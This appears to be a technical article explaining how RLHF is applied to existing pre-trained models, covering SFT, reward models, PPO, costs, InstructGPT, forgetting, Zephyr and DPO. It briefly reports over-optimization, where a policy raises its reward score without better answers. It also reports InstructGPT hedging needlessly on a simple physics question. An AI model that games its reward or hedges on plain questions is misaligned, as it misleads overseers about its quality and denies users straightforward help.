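# Applying RLHF to an existing pre-trained model instead of training one from scratch

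## What RLHF changes in a model that already exists

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answer people prefer and less likely to give the kinds they reject. A developer who cannot afford to train a language model from scratch can still use RLHF, because RLHF for language models has from the start meant adjusting a model that someone has already trained. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this starting point among the main differences between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program begins with random behaviour and improves by trial and error.

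Researchers had already used human preferences to train agents in fairly simple simulated environments. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the idea to language models. The team started with an exact copy of GPT-2, an already trained model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Using 5,000 human comparisons, they trained the copy to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, used the same approach to train larger models, in the style of GPT-2's successor GPT-3, to summarize Reddit posts.

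### One post and two summaries

One of those posts shows what each stage does. A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first date tomorrow and that he and the girl will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and would like tips. The task is to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A pre-trained model, or base model, has only learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a Reddit post, it will continue the text in some plausible way, which might be a summary but might equally be a reply from another user. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the summary more likely by training the model to imitate example answers. Reddit users often summarize their own posts, so Stiennon and colleagues used those summaries as examples, keeping about 123,000 posts after filtering. Companies make instruct models, the kind most people use in chatbots,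 by applying SFT to instructions and conversations of every sort, usually followed by some preference training.

In one machine-written summary of the post, the writer is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring. In another, this is his first date ever, they are cycling there, and he is nervous. If a labeller picks the second summary, that choice is one item of preference data. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such items and trained a reward model on choices of this kind. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model, altered to output a single number. Training pushes that number higher for the chosen summary than for the rejected one.

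The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the model in training, starts as another copy of the SFT model. It writes a new summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable, while a penalty (the KL penalty) discourages it from moving far from the starting model. This process isn't designed to teach the policy English or what people do at beaches. If the base model lacks a language or a specialist field, developers usually supply it beforehand through continued pre-training, which is more next-token prediction on text from that language or field. Post-training means everything after pre-training, including SFT and RLHF.

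### Why RLHF fails from a random start

GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. A copy with random parameters would choose among them more or less evenly. The shortest summaries that Stiennon and colleagues kept in their data were 24 tokens long, and there are about 10¹¹³ possible strings of that length, practically all of them gibberish. A labeller comparing two of these strings would have no reason to prefer either, so the reward model could not learn from the comparisons what makes a summary good.

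Researchers knew of the difficulty well before RLHF was applied to language models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) quantified it using perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A random model had a perplexity of about 10,000, while a good one trained on the same data had a perplexity of 50. The paper's solution was to train by imitation first and introduce reinforcement learning gradually. The reward model in RLHF also depends on pre-training, because judging text requires an understanding of language. This is why Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on GPT-2 as well.

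In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how capable the starting model has to be, using a toy task that rewarded a model only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. The difference in size could have affected this, but the researchers saw the same pattern when they artificially raised and lowered the starting probability within a single model. However, a model can learn something it almost never did before if the reward gives credit for getting closer, for example by counting how many letters are still wrong. A reward model does give graded scores, but it learned them from text by a competent model, so there is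 little reason to trust its ranking of one piece of gibberish over another.

RLHF mostly works with behaviour the model already has. In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that the tuned GPT-2 largely copied whole sentences. The original model had copied occasionally, and because the copied sentences were accurate and labellers rewarded accuracy, tuning made copying more common. Reinforcement learning can also bring out behaviour that the model rarely shows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess games and then on chess puzzles with a reward for the right solution. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also strengthened some wrong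 ones. The quality of pre-training predicted how well a model would do after reinforcement learning, and a language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. For a developer who starts from an existing model, the choice of model therefore matters at least as much as the tuning.

### The difference in cost

The standard estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

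where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, running the network forward takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice that.

Olmo 3 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 32 billion parameters, and its main pre-training phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) in *Olmo 3*. That gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. Ai2 used Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which have a peak speed of 989.4 trillion operations a second, the figure used in *It's All Training* (2026). No real training run reaches the peak. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% of it on a closely related chip, and at 40% the Olmo run would take about 740,000 GPU-hours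 (hours of work by one chip). Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured about 1.05 million, so the estimate is some 30% too low, which is tolerable for a formula with two inputs. At $2 an hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the measured run cost about $2.1 million.

A small tuning run on the same model might use 10,000 prompts with eight 500-token answers to each, or 40 million tokens in total. By the same formula, that takes 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or between five and six GPU-hours at 40% of peak. This estimate is too low because PPO also has to generate the answers, score them, compare them with the starting model's probabilities and train a second network that estimates future reward. If all of these networks are the same size, the total roughly triples. The chips also sit idle much of the time. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another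 open model, puts utilization in post-training well below 10%. At 5%, the tripled computation takes about 130 GPU-hours and costs about $260.

Published post-training runs are much larger than this, since their makers want a general assistant and not a better summarizer:

| Model | GPU-hours to reach the base model | GPU-hours of post-training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (Morrison and colleagues) | 246,513 | 4,169 | 59 to 1 |
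| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (Morrison and colleagues) | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 157 to 1 |
| *EngGPT2* | about 249,000 | about 4,000 | 62 to 1 |

The Olmo base figures include a first round of SFT that the instruct models share with Ai2's reasoning models. Even in the 2020 summarization work, reinforcement learning on the model with 6.7 billion parameters took substantial compute, about 320 GPU-days on older chips.

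These are all final runs, which take less computation than the work leading up to them. At Ai2, experiments and failed attempts took 82% of all computing time, and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. Developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few runs, according to an appendix on training costs published by Manning. A developer who follows someone else's recipe avoids much of that, but not all of it, because new data nearly always requires new settings. For the $260 run above, even a hundredfold overhead comes to $26,000.

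Pre-training a small model costs about the same. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, estimate about $26,000 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 320 billion training tokens, assuming rented A100 chips (the generation before the H100) at $1.50 an hour and 40% utilization. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) built the model for *EvoLM*, as part of a suite for studying training. It roughly matches Qwen1.5-4B, an older open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on basic language tests, but it is poor at mathematics. A sister model with half the pre-training averaged 22% on school and competition math problems after training on extra mathematical text and SFT, and 28% after reinforcement learning was added.

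The cost of pre-training has kept falling. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on consumer graphics cards for under $6,900. The model approaches the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model that is free to download. By the same accounting, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, also free to download, cost over $1.5 million to train. Pre-training a small model makes sense for someone who wants to study pre-training or needs full control of the data, but someone who only wants a model to apply RLHF to would be paying for a weaker starting point than the free ones.

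Continued pre-training takes more compute than RLHF but less than training from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that took about 76,000 GPU-hours to adapt to South-East Asian languages with 200 billion more tokens. Training Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million GPU-hours.

### Which model to start from

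Starting from an open-weight base model gives the developer the most freedom but also takes the most work. Within the terms of the model's licence, the developer can continue its pre-training and use SFT to shape how it talks. But the developer has to find or write example answers for everything the finished model should do, including behaviour users take for granted, such as stopping at the end of an answer. Developers can skip SFT. Ai2 has released versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, but it did this for research, on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer.

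With an open-weight instruct model, someone else has already done this work. The developer can go straight to collecting preferences about the few behaviours that matter to the product, which is the sensible starting point for most small projects. The drawback is that the model keeps its maker's choices, including those about tone and refusals, and the KL penalty then holds the policy close to them. RLHF may also improve the model less. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped less when they had repeated the SFT examples too many times, although their evidence comes from 1-billion-parameter models doing mathematics.

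Ziegler and colleagues found that the same reinforcement learning method produced quite different summarizers from two starting models. One was plain GPT-2, and the other was a version that had first had SFT on human-written summaries. They used 60,000 labels for each. After training, the first model copied whole sentences from the Reddit posts 71% of the time, and the second did so 6% of the time. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each, 26 of the first model's were accurate, compared with 11 of the second's.

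Sometimes developers can't start from a base model because none has been released, as Ettinger and colleagues point out about Qwen 3 32B. Other organizations, including Ai2, publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. The checkpoints let developers start from an earlier point in training, and the data lets them check whether the model was trained on the test questions. If it was, an apparent gain from tuning may mean very little.

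The remaining option is a hosted closed model, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. These are often the most capable models available, but the owner keeps the weights. Customers can prompt them, but can tune them only with the methods the owner offers, and only for as long as it offers them.

### The cheaper alternatives

Before paying for any of this, a developer should find out how far a good prompt goes. Prompting needs no training, works on closed models, and takes minutes to change. SFT comes next: it needs example answers and one fairly simple training job. Reinforcement learning, by Lambert's account, calls for a far larger investment in infrastructure than either SFT or the simpler methods of preference tuning. Ai2 says that a single machine with H100 chips can fine-tune its earlier OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, whereas PPO may have to keep four networks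 of that size running at once. (LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, reduces the burden.)

Early results favour RLHF over both the unmodified pre-trained model and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the Reddit experiments of 2019, labellers chose the RLHF model's summaries over those of unmodified GPT-2 96% of the time. In 2020, labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues' explanation is that SFT trains a model to match its examples token by token, so it penalises an invented fact no more than a different choice of synonym, and the model learns to imitate bad examples along with good ones. In RLHF, a person comparing two summaries can mark one down for inventing a fact.

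There are reasons to discount these numbers. RLHF made the summaries longer, and length accounts for about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. In the 2019 work, labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the summaries written by the model trained on 60,000 labels. Unmodified GPT-2 is also a weak baseline by present standards. The relevant baseline today is a well-prompted instruct model, which has usually had preference training already.

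The most important gap, which Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could not afford to test SFT on high-quality example summaries produced with as much effort as their RLHF data. Their SFT models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while their RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of paid, carefully supervised labelling. A developer with a fixed budget for human work has to choose between collecting comparisons and commissioning better examples, and the 2020 results do not settle which is better. The case for comparisons is strongest where people can recognize a good answer much faster than they can write one. Where an expert can write the ideal answer in a few minutes, a few hundred such answers and a round of SFT are the better first purchase.

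## InstructGPT: the three-stage method applied to GPT-3

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by applying RLHF to GPT-3, a base model it had trained two years earlier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes the procedure and its results. Earlier RLHF projects had tuned a model for one narrow task, such as summarizing Reddit posts. InstructGPT had to handle the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers, including stories, advertisements, rewritten emails and lists of baby names. The team tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, each through SFT on written answers and then PPO against a reward model. According to Lambert, this was the accepted recipe for post-training around the time ChatGPT came out, and later recipes have added more stages and data.

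### Written demonstrations

GPT-3 often treated an instruction as text to continue. In one example the researchers chose to illustrate this, someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and the largest GPT-3 model responded with three more writing assignments.

To correct this, about 40 contractors wrote the answers they thought a good assistant would give, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, because customers rarely typed instructions into a model that didn't follow them. They based some of these prompts on the plans people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. The team made several prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of examples, so there were fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks. The answers were mostly short, averaging 38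 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts.

In early 2021, OpenAI put the first model trained this way on its Playground, a web page where customers can try models. It notified customers that it might use their prompts to train later models. Those prompts made up most of the data for the next two stages. The team took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, removed personal information from the training set, and made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

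During SFT, the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data, which is usually a sign of overfitting. Human ratings still improved with more passes, and the team settled on 16. They chose between versions of the SFT model using the reward model's scores, which predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

### Scores from rankings

For the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt instead of writing their own. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,207 training prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties.

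Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Training on comparisons requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Ouyang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, which allowed the team to shift the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

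Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

loss = − average of ln σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ).

Here w is the answer that the labeller placed higher, l is the one placed lower, and ln is the natural logarithm. The average covers all K(K − 1)/2 pairs from a ranking of K answers, and then all the prompts. At first the team shuffled the pairs as if they were unrelated, and the reward model overfitted in one pass over the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight different pairs. Training on all the pairs from one ranking together solved this. It also saved computation, since the model processed each answer only once.

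All three policies used the same reward model, with 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. The 6-billion-parameter model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data it had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was limited room for a better reward model to help.

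### Reinforcement learning against the scores

The third stage needed prompts but no new human labels. The policy started from a version of GPT-3 that had made two passes through the written demonstrations. It wrote answers to 31,144 customer prompts, and training increased the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model it started from, which stays fixed. The second term is the KL penalty. Its average over the policy's own answers is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, and the team used 0.02. Human ratings were poor both with no penalty and with β at 2. (Without a penalty, the policy is more exposed to over-optimization,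 where the score rises and the answers do not improve.)

As an example with invented scores, suppose a customer asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Answer A makes five specific suggestions and scores 1.5. Answer B makes three vague ones and scores 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·²), or 77%. If the labeller prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the labeller prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46, and training changes the scores more.

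Suppose that during reinforcement learning the policy writes answer A, which is 50 tokens long, and that each token is 1.2 times as probable as it was under the SFT model. The whole answer is then 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as probable. The natural logarithm of 9,100 is 9.12, so the penalty is 0.02 × 9.12 = 0.18 and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.32. A third answer of the same length might score 1.7 but consist of tokens that are each twice as probable as before. Its penalty would be 0.02 × 50 × ln 2 = 0.69, leaving a reward of 1.01, which is lower than answer A's despite the higher score.

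PPO is the algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the policy. In each round, the policy wrote 512 answers and the reward model scored every one as a whole. A further network, the value function, estimated at each token how much reward was still to come. The difference between the result and this estimate is the token's advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, by maximizing for each token

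min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage ).

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and "clip" keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an update has made a good token 20% more probable, raising its probability further in that round doesn't improve the objective. The KL penalty limits how much the policy changes over the whole run.

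The team used each batch of answers once, in eight portions, and then generated new ones with the updated policy. This made the training data on-policy, meaning it came from the current version of the model. After 500 rounds, the policy had generated 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt.

### People and computation

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Written by customers | Human work on each prompt |
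|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

OpenAI hired the contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test. The researchers compared the candidates' rankings and flagging of sensitive text with their own, and graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Those who passed received training and detailed instructions, which the researchers revised during the project, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Most comparisons were judged by only one labeller each, because using several would have cost too much.

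SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Together, the two tuning runs used 1.8% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. On H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, 60 petaflop/s-days would cost about $7,300 if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and $58,000 at 5%. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a guide for engineers, points out that the compute figures exclude the cost of collecting human labels. They also exclude failed and exploratory runs, although Ouyang and colleagues say that the total cost, including data and experiments, was still a fraction of what GPT-3 cost.

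### What the labellers preferred

The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These labellers were the same contractors who had produced the training data, but the prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Most of the comparison was indirect. Labellers judged each model's answers against those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and the small InstructGPT beat that model more often than GPT-3 did.

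Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples that made it more likely to follow instructions. That prompt came from a small competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out ideas. InstructGPT also beat the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, which suggests that the rankings and reinforcement learning added a good deal to the demonstrations. Like the 2020 results, this doesn't show whether money is better spent on demonstrations or on rankings and reinforcement learning, since InstructGPT used both.

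This test could have been biased towards InstructGPT in two ways. First, the reward model had learned from the judges, so they might have been rewarding their own tastes. To check, the team hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Second, the prompts might have favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. The results were much the same on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3.

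The labellers weren't the customers, and neither check corrects for that. They had to guess from the prompt alone what its writer wanted, and they could reward answers that merely looked right. Some measures of accuracy did improve. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for offensive text. It showed no significant improvement on two tests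 of social bias.

InstructGPT also sometimes hedged on simple questions. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result, followed by a list of the factors involved. The researchers suspect that this habit came partly from their labelling instructions, because they had instructed labellers to reward answers that express uncertainty. A developer who gives labellers similar instructions should expect the same hedging.

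### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some things it had done well, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. The following scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher is better on all four tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
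| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. To remedy the losses, the team also trained the policy during PPO to predict text from GPT-3's pre-training data. This adds γ × the average of ln π(t) to the formula, where t is a passage of pre-training text and γ is a weight, set at 27.8. Most of the losses disappeared, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. Scores on translation and DROP remained below GPT-3's.

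A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Raising β to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered the reward considerably and still didn't fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. One plausible reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts. When those prompts are customers' requests for stories and advertisements, a decline in the policy's French has little effect on the penalty.

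The remedy probably accounted for most of the computation in the third stage. The team used eight pre-training passages for every answer the policy wrote, or about 2 million in all. If each passage filled the model's 2,048-token context, they contained 4.2 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training on them would have taken about 51 of the published 60 petaflop/s-days. The reinforcement learning itself may therefore have used much less computation than the published figure implies.

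### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

In the table above, PPO without pre-training text lost more than SFT on three of the four tests. The comparison is rough, because the PPO models did not start from the SFT model in the table. Experiments since 2025 have mostly suggested that SFT loses more than reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter instruct model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for both methods and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task and hardly changed its other scores, whereas SFT lowered those scores, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

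Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a new task usually has many acceptable solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more common, so it tends to end at a nearby solution. SFT pulls the model towards whatever solution the examples happen to use. The KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition problem and 71% in the language models. In the toy problem, they also calculated which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that the distance from the original model matters more than the algorithm.

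Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs, so they credit the on-policy data. SFT also forgot much less when they had the model generate new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but generating all the answers once, from the original model, wasn't enough. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than SFT did, but that the model learned the new task more slowly.

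The strongest challenge to this work is about how the researchers tuned SFT. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, the setting where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched the gains from reinforcement learning and did essentially no damage to the model's other abilities. They also compared two SFT runs on tool use. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored about one percentage point lower on tool use but kept nine points more of the model's other abilities, so a developer who compared only tool-use scores would have picked the model that forgot more.

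Careful settings did not always prevent SFT from harming other abilities. On questions from the American bar exam, the best SFT run gained 23 points but lost 10 on other abilities. An on-policy method that learns from the same examples gained 27 and lost 5. Joshi and colleagues conclude that on-policy training works across a wider range of settings, but that either method can do serious harm if nobody checks the model's older abilities. The check can be fairly small, since three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led them to the same settings as their full set of nine categories.

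This evidence is less reassuring for RLHF, because both Shenfeld's and Chen's teams rewarded answers that a program could mark as right or wrong. InstructGPT's reward came from a model of human preferences, applied to open-ended writing, and its losses were large until the team added pre-training text. This difference could explain the conflicting results, but so could the size of the models, the length of training or the choice of tests. A developer who trains on human preferences shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning will protect the model from such losses.

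Small training runs can also greatly reduce accuracy on one task while barely affecting another. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using LoRA and direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. About two thirds of the pairs favoured long, detailed answers over shortened ones with the figures removed. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy fell by half a point at extracting facts from filings, 3.5 points at writing tool commands, and 30 points at sorting requests into five categories, where the right answer was a bare label. These drops occurred even though training changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters and included an extra term to preserve the preferred answers. Accuracy fell most where the required format least resembled the preference data, although three tasks are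 too few to establish that as the cause.

Yuan also had a false alarm partway through training, when extraction accuracy seemed to drop to 62%. Most of the apparent errors were harmless format changes, such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and accuracy was 99% with those accepted. Reading some of the failed answers is therefore worthwhile before trying to repair a loss.

OpenAI's fix needs the original pre-training data, which many makers of open-weight models, unlike Ai2, do not release. Mixing in text that the model itself has written may be a substitute. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University and Alibaba trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a series of tasks. With ordinary SFT, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying the model's own outputs, in an amount equal to 10% of the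 data, reduced the drop to 0.65 points, and 1% reduced it to 2.3. These were SFT runs, and the abilities at risk came from earlier fine-tuning, so it is not yet known whether the method would protect a base model's French during RLHF.

### What another developer can reuse

The procedure carries over well to other developers. None of its steps depends on technology that only OpenAI has, the reward model can be much smaller than the policy, and a few dozen labellers were enough to train it. OpenAI also began without the instruction prompts it needed and had contractors write them, which a developer with no users can do too. It is also encouraging that tuning took little computation compared with pretraining, but GPT-3's pretraining was very large, and a developer who adapts an open-weight model has no comparable computation of their own to make the tuning look small.

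The 85% win rate over GPT-3 is a poor guide to how much a second round of tuning will improve an instruct model. Labellers liked InstructGPT in large part because it did as they asked, which an instruct model already does.

Besides its own base model and pre-training data, OpenAI had researchers who could screen labellers, rewrite instructions and settle difficult cases. The consistency of the contractors' preferences depended on that supervision, and even with it, two labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. A small company may have an advantage here if its product serves one profession, because a few practitioners can represent its users better than 40 contractors could represent everyone who used GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues describe their result as alignment to a specific group of people for a specific application. Their labellers were mostly English speakers from the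 United States and South-East Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

The customers' prompts may be the hardest part to replace. They made up 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO. To test public data as a substitute, the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Even the SFT model, trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts, did slightly better than either. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. A developer with a working product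 can collect prompts like these, with its users' permission, before paying anyone to label an answer.

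## Tülu 3: an open recipe applied to Llama 3.1

Ai2 first released Tülu 3, a family of language models built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 base models, in November 2024. The models have 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta had released its own instruct versions of Llama 3.1, but not the data used to train them. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from the base models and published the data, code and settings for every later step, along with a copy of the model after each stage.

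Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to judge responses, a job OpenAI had paid contractors to do for InstructGPT. It then tuned the model on those preferences with DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. It used PPO, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning algorithm, only in the last stage, where a program checked whether each answer was right.

### Zephyr, the forerunner

A year earlier, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had tried a smaller version of the same idea in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They turned Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, into a chatbot without collecting any human labels. They began with SFT on UltraChat, a public set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model made capitalization errors and tended to open its answers by saying that it had no personal experiences, even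 when the question was about cleaning a car. The team fixed the capitalization in the data and filtered it down to about 200,000 conversations.

The preferences came from UltraFeedback, another public dataset. It has 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models and GPT-4's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Researchers call labels like these AI feedback. Tunstall and colleagues paired the answer with the highest average score with a random one of the other three, and trained on the pairs with DPO. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips, which is at most 64 GPU-hours, or $96 at $1.50 per GPU-hour.

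Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times its size and which Meta tuned on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading closed models at mathematics and coding, and the team did not work on safety. The MT-Bench result is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 both supplied the preferences used in training and graded the test. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers that may be wrong, as well as models trained on its own outputs.

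Their comparison of training stages is more useful to other developers. After one pass of SFT on UltraChat, the model scored 6.64. A further round of SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers lowered this to 6.19, while using DPO instead, on pairs of best and rejected answers, raised it to 7.00. The rejected answers evidently contained information that the good ones alone did not. On AlpacaEval, the other chat test, the gain from DPO was within the margin of error. DPO applied directly to the base model reached only 4.76. The resulting model could answer a question but then kept generating the markers that open new turns in a conversation, so SFT has to come first.

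### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO was new when the Zephyr team used it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective that InstructGPT's PPO stage maximizes: the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

that is, the reward minus the KL penalty, with π₀ again standing for the starting model.

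The first step is to find the policy that makes this average as large as possible. The solution is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

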